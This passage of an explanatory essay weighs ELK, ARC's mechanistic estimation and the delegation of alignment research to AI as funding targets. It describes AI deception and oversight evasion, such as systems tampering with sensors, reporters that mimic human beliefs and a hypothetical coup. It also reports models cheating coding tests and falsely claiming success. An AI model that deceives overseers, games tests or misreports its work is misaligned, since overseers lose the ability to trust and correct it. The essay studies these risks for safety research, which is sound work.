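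This works until the system can find plans too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. Both produce the same video, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond would still be there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

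Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras would be sensible but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool any set of sensors, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Instead, developers could give the predictor a second output, a "reporter" that answers questions. They would train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. The trouble is that two very different reporters give the same answers in the easy cases:

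- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief uses a trick that people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training on easy cases favors neither if people label those cases correctly, but it favors the human simulator if they make mistakes, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

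### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work and a bad reporter that the method could then produce. The builder can reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If neither reply works, the proposal fails, however unlikely the breaker's story is.

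In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalizes it. But the breaker can propose a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would do perfectly in training but still miss any trick that depends on something people don't understand.

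In another round, the builder rewards reporters whose answers to many questions are consistent. Honest answers about the same facts agree automatically, whereas a dishonest reporter has to do extra computation to make its answers agree. The breaker replies that the dishonest answers only have to pass the checks people can apply. The computation this takes depends on how people think, not on how complicated the predictor is, so for a complicated enough predictor, deceiving people may take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe this counterargument as far from watertight.

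A counterexample counts only if the system understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this the "narrow" version of the problem. Suppose tiny machines secretly control part of Bob's brain. If Bob picks 7 when asked for a random number, the reporter is allowed to say that he picked it by chance. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter is not allowed to say that he did so because he learned it in school.

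The game is useful for testing whether a method is sufficient, because a single failure refutes that claim. It is less helpful for estimating how much a method would improve safety. A method that works in 99% of worlds and one that works in 1% both lose the game, although a funder would much prefer the first.

### What would a solution be sufficient for?

Christiano and colleagues think that a solution to ELK that works even in the worst case may be enough for outer alignment (rewarding the right thing) if developers combine it with "imitative generalization", "amplification" and "indirect normativity". They don't claim that solving ELK would make AI safe.

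They illustrate the plan with Cakey, an AI system that learns by baking cakes and receiving a score from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is capable enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 for the rest of time. The developers want the knowledge that Cakey would have acquired, without creating a system that is after high scores. Their plan has four steps:

1. They search for instructions that would let people bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This is imitative generalization. The people have AI assistants to help them follow the instructions, which is amplification.
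2. The most useful instructions may be impossible to understand, such as "run this physics simulation". A solution to ELK connects the contents of the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone in it is alive.
3. People use this knowledge to score possible futures. They needn't know what an ideal future looks like. They can favor futures in which humans are safe and keep their options open, and leave the difficult questions to their future selves. This is indirect normativity.
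4. Developers train a new system with these scores as its reward.

If we write E for ELK and G, A and N for the other three ideas, the claim is

E ∧ G ∧ A ∧ N → outer alignment.

ELK is one part of a package, like the short circuit in Mackie's house fire. Christiano and colleagues believe it contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan. That is a good reason to work on it first, but the other parts could still fail, and the researchers acknowledge many possible problems at every step.

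They expect narrow questions to be enough because of indirect normativity. A person today can't judge the distant future, but can compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow by asking ordinary questions, such as whether each has eaten. The person then chooses the version they trust most to make the next choice. After many such steps, the person choosing may understand things that nobody understands now. This assumes that powerful AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it gathers resources for them, and that people are content to put off the big decisions.

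### What the plan would leave open

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect version of the plan would not remove the risk of catastrophe. The new system in step 4 might still fail at inner alignment, behaving well throughout training and then seeking power once in use.

They expect the techniques that solve ELK to help with inner alignment too, because both problems call for a training method that selects an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score. Suppose that, with ELK solved, the rest of the plan for outer alignment has a 0.6 chance of working and inner alignment has an independent 0.3 chance. The chance of achieving both is then 0.18. If the same techniques raised the chance of inner alignment to 0.6, the chance of both would double to 0.36. Half of the benefit would then depend on the techniques carrying over to inner alignment, which nobody has demonstrated.

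Narrow questions also miss subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world designs a ten-second advertisement. Someone watches it and, five years later, decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing that happens in between looks wrong, so the answers to narrow questions don't reveal the problem.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with versions of them who saw other advertisements, almost all of whom would think poorly of a future full of paperclips. But the AI system would then have to work out what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after ELK is solved. The comparison would also mislead if people slowly went mad in most unfamiliar atmospheres, because averaging over possible atmospheres would make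 madness look like the normal result of reflection.

### Could an honest reporter miss a stolen diamond?

*Is ELK enough?*, a post based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, questions an earlier part of the argument, namely that a solution to ELK would tell people where the diamond is.

A plan could permanently tamper with every sensor and feed in whatever the sensors would have shown if the system had done nothing. The post calls this "going into the matrix". The predictor would no longer need to track the real diamond, because it would never affect the sensors again. To save computation, a "lazy" predictor could use its one diamond variable for the fake diamond instead. The direct translator would translate that variable faithfully and answer that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief had taken it.

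People could avoid this mistake by also asking whether the plan tampers with the sensors. The predictor has to know about the tampering, because the shortcut works only if the tampering lasts. That question may also fail in the post's other example, where the plan builds a "child AI" that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the child will do, only that the camera will go on showing a diamond, much as you can predict that you will lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess without predicting his moves. A lazy predictor may never work out whether anyone tampers with the sensors, so people would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with them.

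In each case, some question would expose the bad plan, but people would have to think to ask it. The post raises the concern that there may be many more such cases and that nobody could be sure of having asked enough questions.

Neither example is a failure of ELK itself, because the reporter leaves out nothing the predictor knows. One commenter asks how these examples could end in disaster if a system can't exploit facts it doesn't have. They could because a separate planner, the component that chooses the actions, may have those facts. Another comment compares this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. The reporter can draw on what the planner knows if the planner and predictor share most of their computation, or if the reporter can read the planner's internals. The post's author accepted that the result applies only where overseers lack access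 to the planner, and pointed out that the 2021 report doesn't mention needing that access.

The matrix example is also weaker than it looks, because Christiano and colleagues already want the reporter to reveal whether the video really comes from the camera. The child AI is a more serious problem. People could reject any plan that creates something the predictor can't predict, but this might rule out some of the most useful plans. The sufficiency claim therefore needs at least one more condition, that the reporter can draw on everything the planner knows.

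### Dealing with the risk, or avoiding it

Christiano and colleagues come closest to a claim of necessity when they argue that people will somehow have to "deal with or avoid" the risk that powerful AI systems know crucial facts they don't reveal. Suppose AI systems build a factory in Tanzania that is too complicated for anyone to understand. It might be making tiny drones that will kill everyone. Nobody the researchers had spoken to was willing to simply trust that such projects were harmless, with no way for people to find out.

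But they also describe two hopes that optimists about alignment seem to rely on, and neither involves a worst-case solution.

- *ELK is easy in practice.* Training on easy questions may turn out to produce honest answers to hard ones. Or researchers may find another method that works on the systems people actually build, although a breaker could imagine a system on which it fails.
- *Weaker systems are enough.* Developers may be able to make do for a while with AI systems that they train through debate or similar methods. Those systems could then help bring about a safer situation, for instance by solving alignment.

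If W is a worst-case solution, H is an easier practical method and V is getting through with weaker systems, their argument supports

safety → W ∨ H ∨ V.

This claim is much weaker than "safety → W", which would make a worst-case solution necessary. Christiano and colleagues don't make the stronger claim, and they write in a footnote that they aren't claiming their research method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. The weaker claim gives a funder no reason to support work on W rather than on H or V.

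Even the weaker claim has exceptions. Developers might never build systems like the SmartVault, though Christiano and colleagues worry that somebody will if such systems are very effective. Or AI systems might keep secrets but turn out to be benevolent, as they would if the factory happened to be making medicine. It would be reckless to count on this, but the possibility raises the chance that we would be safe without a solution.

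The earlier necessity check shows how strong the claim about W would be. According to the report, whose authors held different views, Christiano would give "perhaps a 50% chance" that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all. If a used solution were necessary, the chance of safety would therefore be at most 50%. The limit falls further once we allow for finding and using the solution. If researchers would find an existing solution in time with probability 0.4, and developers would then use it with probability 0.75, the chance of safety could be no higher than

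0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15.

Anyone who accepts these figures and thinks that AI is more than 15% likely to turn out safe has to reject strict necessity.

Christiano's later views also allow for a bypass. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Patel summarizes the hope as AI systems working out a solution while AI is rapidly improving. This is a version of V, and it doesn't require anyone to solve ELK in the worst case first.

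### The worlds where a solution would help most

Christiano and colleagues' most defensible claim is that a worst-case solution would considerably improve humanity's chances of survival if AI advances quickly or if people fail to coordinate their response to it. They call the search for such a solution ARC's "plan A".

A method that depends on people outsmarting AI systems may fail soon after the systems reach human level. Researchers can notice the failure and develop another method if AI progress is slow, but with fast progress they need one that already works for much more capable systems.

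In an uncoordinated world, some developer will probably use any kind of AI that gives it an advantage, even at considerable risk. Safety methods that make systems slower or less capable will then lose out. The report's formal statement of ELK therefore requires the honest system to run in about the same time as the original and do its main task about as well. Even a reckless developer could adopt a solution that met these conditions with little loss of speed or performance.

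However, a solution would help most in the worlds where researchers have the least time to find it. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and consider a research project on ELK with these invented effects.

| World | Increase in the chance of a solution | Gain from a solution | Value of the project there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Fast progress | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

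The project's value is the average of the last column, 0.0055. Multiplying the average increase, 0.06, by the average gain, 0.175, would give 0.0105, nearly twice as much. This would overstate the value because the project is least likely to succeed where success matters most.

Christiano told Patel that there may be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. For a funder who agrees, this makes a finished solution more valuable and a five-year project less valuable.

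Research on ELK could also help without producing a solution. Experimenters can learn from each counterexample what kind of failure to look for, and they can try the failed proposals if their current methods stop working. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would improve the chances of both H and V. A funder should add these benefits to the project's value, since the gain from a worst-case solution doesn't include them.

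### The forecasts and the prize contest

In December 2021, Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year, meaning progress that would qualitatively change how he and his coauthors saw the problem. In the report, they were also optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon opened the builder's role to the public, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, every new entry had to answer all the counterexamples that ARC had already posted. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No prize exceeded $20,000, though ARC had offered up to $50,000, which suggests that it saw no proposal as close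 to a solution.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned from designing reporters to explaining why AI models behave as they do. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides ARC's new plan for solving ELK into three tasks: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a given instance of a behavior happened for the usual reason. In the SmartVault, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If the system could detect when a video showed one for some other reason, people would know to be suspicious. In the post, ARC predicts significant progress within six months on defining and checking explanations, and considers finding them the main technical risk.

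The prediction about checking looks poor in hindsight. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now calls this task "mechanistic anomaly detection". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, reports that nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

Christiano's 25% is harder to fault. Suppose we conclude from the contest and the change of plan that major progress did not come within the year. Forecasters who gave major progress a 25% or 5% chance would have given this outcome a 75% or 95% chance, respectively. The outcome therefore favors the 5% forecast by a factor of only 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3.

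### What ARC is working on now

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's behavior better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* credits this goal for most of the center's progress in 2025.

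Random tests are a poor way to find rare catastrophes. If a system causes no catastrophe in a million random tests, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every million uses will cause one. Over a billion uses, that rate still allows nearly 3,000 catastrophes. The system may also behave differently when it isn't being tested.

ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimates, which draw on how a network works and never assume that its unobserved behavior resembles its observed behavior. The researcher's account illustrates the difference with the question of whether more of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. Someone relying on the sample would conclude that about 52% of all the numbers have an even number of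 prime factors. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the two kinds should be equally common, and adjusts only for the numbers it has checked. Its estimate stays very close to 50%, because 40 extra even cases are negligible among a billion. If the starting argument is wrong, ARC expects that a better argument exists that explains why, and researchers could then give that argument to the estimator.

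ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling on average. ARC hopes to use such estimators to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to make that probability small.

| Ingredient | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of system | ARC has several, including one for simple networks with random weights |
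| Ways to detect structure as training creates it, and to give it to the estimator | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example |
| Ways to handle real-world data | ARC has identified definite technical questions but done little work on them |
| A definition of the behavior to reward | The researcher considers this the most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Optional, and mostly on the back burner |

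The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains that some sets of subproblems combine "conjunctively", so researchers have to solve them all, while others combine "disjunctively", so any one solution will do. The plan needs all of the first four ingredients but can do without anomaly detection. The researcher thinks that a working version of anomaly detection would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend). It would then be sufficient to solve those two problems, though not necessary for either. The definition of what to reward descends from indirect normativity, so an essential part of the 2021 package remains largely undeveloped.

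ARC also believes watching training is necessary for building detectors that a model can't evade. Most cryptographers think it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless. This is a good argument about the worst case, but it doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles networks, so inspecting finished ones might still work in many cases.

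Whether ARC is still trying to solve ELK depends on how we define the problem. Under its current plan, whenever the model learns a fact during training, an estimator is supposed to take in the same fact. If the model then formed a catastrophic plan based on science that people don't know, the estimated risk would rise. No reporter answers questions, so ARC's plan bypasses ELK if solving it means getting a system to report what it knows. The plan does try to solve ELK if that only means making the knowledge available to overseers.

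The results so far are a long way from either goal. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network without running it. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. But the networks are untrained, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit. Hilton compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, from untrained to trained networks, to be much harder.

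ARC had also hoped to prove something stronger than the matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. This would have given AI systems a precise mathematical target to search for, whereas "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified with a computer proof checker. They consider this only a small setback for the original principle and for ARC's overall agenda. But they think spending about a person-year on the stronger conjecture was a mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because AI systems would predictably have a good chance of settling it soon.

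## What if someone else, or an AI system, would solve the subproblem anyway?

Hilton and colleagues regret spending a person-year on the stronger conjecture because an AI system was likely to settle it soon without them. Any project can lose its value if an AI system or other people would soon solve the same problem. The gain from solving a subproblem is the difference between having a solution and not having one, whoever finds it, but a project produces that gain only if nobody else would have found the solution in time.

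Let r be the probability that a project finds a solution in time, and s the independent probability that others do. Without the project, the chance of a solution is s. With it, the chance is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s) = s + r(1 − s),

so the project adds r(1 − s). If r = 0.05 and s = 0.6, it adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which raises the chance of a solution from 60% to 62%. If a solution would raise the probability of safety by 0.2, the project raises it by 0.4 percentage points. Ignoring the other researchers would give a full point.

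Assuming independence tends to overstate what a project adds, because different teams tend to succeed on the same easy problems. Suppose a subproblem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the project succeeds with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.95. If it is hard, the project always fails and the others succeed with probability 0.25. The averages are still 0.05 and 0.6, but the project now adds only 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025, an eighth of the earlier figure. A team whose method works only where everyone else's fails could add the full 0.05.

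In this case the work is redundant because other researchers deliver the same solution. Work on AI conflict can be redundant for a different reason, since solving one problem could leave the solution to another with nothing to prevent.

### When a project mainly brings the solution forward

A convincing argument that a subproblem is necessary will convince other funders too. If they respond by paying for research, s rises and each project adds less. For example, a famous subproblem might have a gain of 0.4 and s = 0.9, and an obscure one a gain of 0.1 and s = 0.2. A project with r = 0.05 would then raise the probability of safety by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.002 on the famous subproblem and by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004 on the obscure one.

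But funders can't all rely on one another. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of solving the subproblem. For each team, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will succeed, so it may conclude that its own work is hardly needed. If all ten withdraw for that reason, the chance of a solution falls from 65% to zero. An estimate of s should therefore depend on who is working on the subproblem, not only on how important people say it is.

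Where others would eventually succeed, a project mainly changes the date. Suppose others will find the solution in four years and the project would find it in three. If there is a 15% chance that developers first need the solution during the fourth year, the project raises the chance of having it in time by 15 percentage points. If nobody will need it for ten years, the earlier date adds nothing to that chance. (This isn't a separate benefit to add to r(1 − s), because a solution that others find too late already counts as a failure in s.)

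To be "in time", a solution also has to come early enough for people to use it. Developers may need a year to test a method and build it into training, and other researchers may need the result before they can start their own work.

### What AI systems solved in 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, which mathematicians had studied for nearly 80 years. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

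The mathematical tools already existed, though apparently no one had used them on this problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can try all known methods and persist longer in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed. An alignment subproblem that is precisely stated and might be solvable with known tools is a natural target for such a system. If AI raises s from 0.2 to 0.9 for that kind of problem, a human project with r = 0.05 adds 0.005 instead of 0.04.

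An AI system may find the answer without providing the understanding that people hoped to gain from the search. Several experts told OpenAI that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that apply elsewhere. A funder who mainly wants those insights should count toward s only the solutions that would provide them.

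AI systems are also doing more of the everyday work of research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An earlier internal experiment compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

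These figures suggest that a funder who estimated s a year ago should estimate it again, but they don't measure how much alignment research AI can do. The 26% covers AI development in general, including work that makes models more capable, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing which problem matters.

### Does this carry over to conceptual problems?

Recognizing a good answer is part of the difficulty in conceptual problems such as "What should we mean by an honest AI system?" or "Does this test on a weak model tell us anything about a stronger one?" A proof checker can confirm a proof without any information about its purpose, but no similar tool can confirm an answer to these questions.

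Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests of how well AI models handle such problems.

- The largest part, with 60% of the weight, asks models to rate arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk. A model does well if its ratings match those of human experts.
- Another 20% measures consistency. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more likely than A alone.
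- The last 20% consists of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of one's own behavior or dealings with near-copies of oneself.

Experts disagree somewhat about the arguments, so even ideal ratings would score only about 85 on the first test. The highest possible score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model in August 2026 scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling on the first test in about a year.

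*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that scores track models' general capabilities, which is evidence that conceptual skill improves along with other abilities. It also found that letting models reason at length before answering doesn't typically help, so spending more computation on each question may not be a quick way to improve their judgment.

A high score wouldn't show that a model can solve open conceptual problems. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could score very well by sharing Cooper's blind spots. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. And the index measures how well a model judges existing arguments, while developing a new theory of honesty would require producing new ones.

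### The case for leaving subproblems to AI

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks we have "a real shot" at safe automation, though there are many ways to fail. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems that are good at such work could then help test and improve methods for automating conceptual research, which Carlsmith expects to be harder to evaluate. On this plan, people have to get the easier kind of automation right and use it well, but they don't have to solve the conceptual problems first.

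AI labor could also make some experiments practical for the first time. In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines a button that summarizes how a model behaves across all the inputs that researchers can safely test. They could press it after every change in training to see the effect. Psychologists can't study people this way, because experiments on humans are slow, expensive and rightly limited by ethics. With AI systems to design and run the tests, researchers might build a detailed science of AI behavior fairly quickly.

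If AI systems can do alignment research for us, much of today's research will turn out to be unnecessary. One alignment researcher, commenting on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, calls weak AI systems that help with alignment both a major reason for optimism and a major reason their own work may not matter in the long term. The researcher also warns that delegating alignment work to AI can fail in "tons of ways", so early research is still worth doing.

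### The case against waiting

Carlsmith's button wouldn't cover the situations that matter most, which are those where a system has a real chance to take over. Nobody can safely test what a system does in those situations, so researchers have to infer it from the system's behavior in other situations, and they may get no second attempt if they are wrong. AI systems can collect far more data for that inference, but somebody still has to judge whether the inference is sound.

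Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research is likely to go wrong in such judgments, even if no system deliberately sabotages it. They describe a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. A mistaken assessment could put a dangerous system in charge of the next assessment. If each of ten assessments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 60%.

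Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an "aether". The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Taking so long to correct this mistake did little harm, but AI developers may not get a chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures by models from earlier in 2026. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch these failures fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible. In open-ended alignment research, they often won't know whether a task has a solution.

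The formula r(1 − s) leaves out this danger because it counts every failure by others as finding no solution. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between finding no solution, where developers know they have failed, and finding a convincing but wrong one. Suppose AI systems have a 70% chance of giving the right answer, a 20% chance of giving none, and a 10% chance of giving a wrong one that developers believe. In the last case, developers may release a system they would otherwise have held back. A human project that only taught people to recognize the wrong answer could be worth funding, even if it had no chance of finding the right one.

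AI could also shorten the time available to solve a subproblem. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because its results eventually show up in objective measures such as revenue and developers can try again after failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment. The comment adds that no amount of work on automating alignment research can remove this risk. For example, at today's pace, researchers might solve a subproblem in two years, and developers might need the solution in three. If AI made alignment research 1.5 times as fast and capabilities research four times as fast, the solution would arrive after 16 months, but developers would need it after nine. Better AI would then have lowered s, even though it sped up work on the subproblem.

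The strength of this objection depends on whether developers would slow down to wait for the solution. It also applies to human researchers, who would be even less likely to finish within nine months. So it supports starting early and showing restraint, but not refusing help from AI.

### Which subproblems can wait?

Developers can't simply rely on AI systems to establish that AI research is trustworthy, because they would already have to trust those systems to believe the answer. Anthropic gives this reason for working soon on sabotage and on "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. It thinks models that could automate much of AI research are plausibly only a couple of years away, and those models would carry out the first important alignment projects done by AI alone. The same reason applies to honesty wherever people have to rely on the word of the AI doing the research.

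Bowkis and colleagues would add the ability to do well on tasks where people are bad at judging the results, such as combining many studies that share assumptions. They see two main ways to train it. Developers could train systems on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgment into easier ones. Nobody yet knows whether either works well enough.

AI systems can help even with these problems. An AI system can write a test for sabotage, and people can check the test by planting sabotage and seeing whether the test catches it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model's research judgment on projects that finished after its training data ends, since people can check its answers against outcomes that weren't in that data.

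Some questions are urgent for a different reason. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans to study a way to make conflict between AI systems less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AI systems might agree to make the same demands as before but settle a failed negotiation by simulating a war instead of fighting one.

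DiGiovanni thinks advanced systems will probably use such methods by default, but the center's work could still matter because people or early AI systems might rule the methods out by accident. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But one of these methods requires a system to adopt a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that draws threats away from what it really cares about. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt one. An exception for that case would have kept the option open with little downside.

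The center therefore plans to study now which early choices would rule out these methods. It would let future AI assistants study other questions, such as how an AI system's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use them. The table applies the same reasoning to several subproblems.

| Subproblem | Can people check an answer without trusting the AI? | What could go wrong if they wait? |
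|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute a stated conjecture | Yes, with a proof checker | Little, unless urgent work depends on it |
| Detect sabotage by AI researchers | Partly, by planting known sabotage | Developers rely on sabotaged research |
| Judge what tests on weak models imply about stronger ones | Only poorly | Developers release a dangerous system |
| Find out which early commitments rule out safe Pareto improvements | Only poorly | Early systems make those commitments |
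| Work out how views on decision theory affect the use of these improvements | Only poorly | Probably less, though early views may influence later ones |

The last row is an example of a problem that can be left for later even though its solutions are hard to check. It is the most debatable row, since DiGiovanni acknowledges that future systems' incentives might depend on earlier systems' views.

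Researchers can also prepare to delegate the subproblem to AI systems. DiGiovanni finds that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, but are useful for some tasks. The center plans to measure which tasks they can do reliably, write well-defined questions for them, and collect arguments that look compelling but contain subtle flaws. This work raises the chance that AI systems will solve the subproblem, so its value comes from increasing s rather than from r. It carries some risk because better conceptual reasoning could also be used for dangerous purposes. For now, the center intends to keep its benchmark private and not offer it to AI companies as a training target.

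### A proved theorem may not solve the safety problem

The work in the first row of the table looks safest to delegate, because a proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But it can't verify that the assumptions describe real AI systems, or that the conclusion is what people meant by "safe". This limitation hardly matters for the unit distance problem, since the formal question is the one mathematicians wanted to answer. An alignment theorem, however, is useful only if we can also learn something from it about systems that nobody has fully described in mathematics.

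Research on safe Pareto improvements has an instructive example. Suppose two companies each send an AI representative to bargain for them. Let Γ be the original situation, Γˢ the one after the companies change their representatives' instructions, and Π the way the representatives would play any situation they are given. For a suitable change, one can prove that

payoffs from Π(Γˢ) ≥ payoffs from Π(Γ)

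for both companies, whatever Π is, within some mild assumptions. This seems to show that the companies should make the change. But the theorem compares the new instructions only with the original ones. If the original instructions give each company 3 and the new ones give each 5, a third set might give the first company 7 and the second 2. The first company would then prefer the third set, and the theorem gives it no reason not to. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements.

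DiGiovanni and others later proved that, under certain conditions, each party would individually choose to take part. Those conditions are themselves open to doubt: the parties commit simultaneously, each can verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different ones, and neither expects the other to bargain harder in ways that would defeat the purpose. The agenda aims to find which of these conditions the result needs. DiGiovanni also wants to rework one of the published algorithms because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

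A proof is useful only if it arrives in time and the theorem captures the safety problem. Suppose the first has a 40% chance, the second has a 50% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of a useful result is then 20%. If AI systems made the proof certain, that chance would rise to 50%, and further progress in theorem proving would add nothing. A human project that improved the formal statement, so that it was 70% likely to capture the problem, would then add 20 percentage points.

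AI can also help researchers state the subproblem. When proofs take little effort, researchers can try many definitions and ask a system to derive absurd consequences from each. A definition of honesty that a deceptive system could satisfy would fail this test. A definition that passes may still be wrong, because the search finds only failures that someone has expressed in the same formal language.

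## How can a funder check such a claim before the subproblem is solved?

A funder often has to judge a claim about an unsolved problem from a few hundred words. To estimate how much a solution would help, the funder needs to know how it would reduce risk, in which worlds, and what else would have to go right. Two large calls for proposals and a yearly review of the field show how much of this people already write down.

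### What the Alignment Project asked applicants

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Applicants began with a problem statement of up to 500 words. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* suggested that they explain the problem, why it was important and relevant to the fund's priorities, how they would solve it, and what was new about the work. The institute then assessed whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Proposals had to meet all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

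Of these criteria, the request to "outline pathways for impact" comes closest to risk reduction. Under the guidance, applicants had to describe how findings would reach the people who could use them, but not what using them would achieve. Applicants also had to consider "potential risks", but this meant risks to the project's feasibility. They did not have to say which scenarios their project was meant for, so a method that works only on AI systems less capable than people could score as well as one meant for superintelligence.

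UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received over 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", an account of how the work is supposed to lead to the result they want. The institute had by then rejected about seven in eight applicants. Understandably, staff didn't do this with everyone, but asking every applicant for two sentences on their theory of change would have taken little effort.

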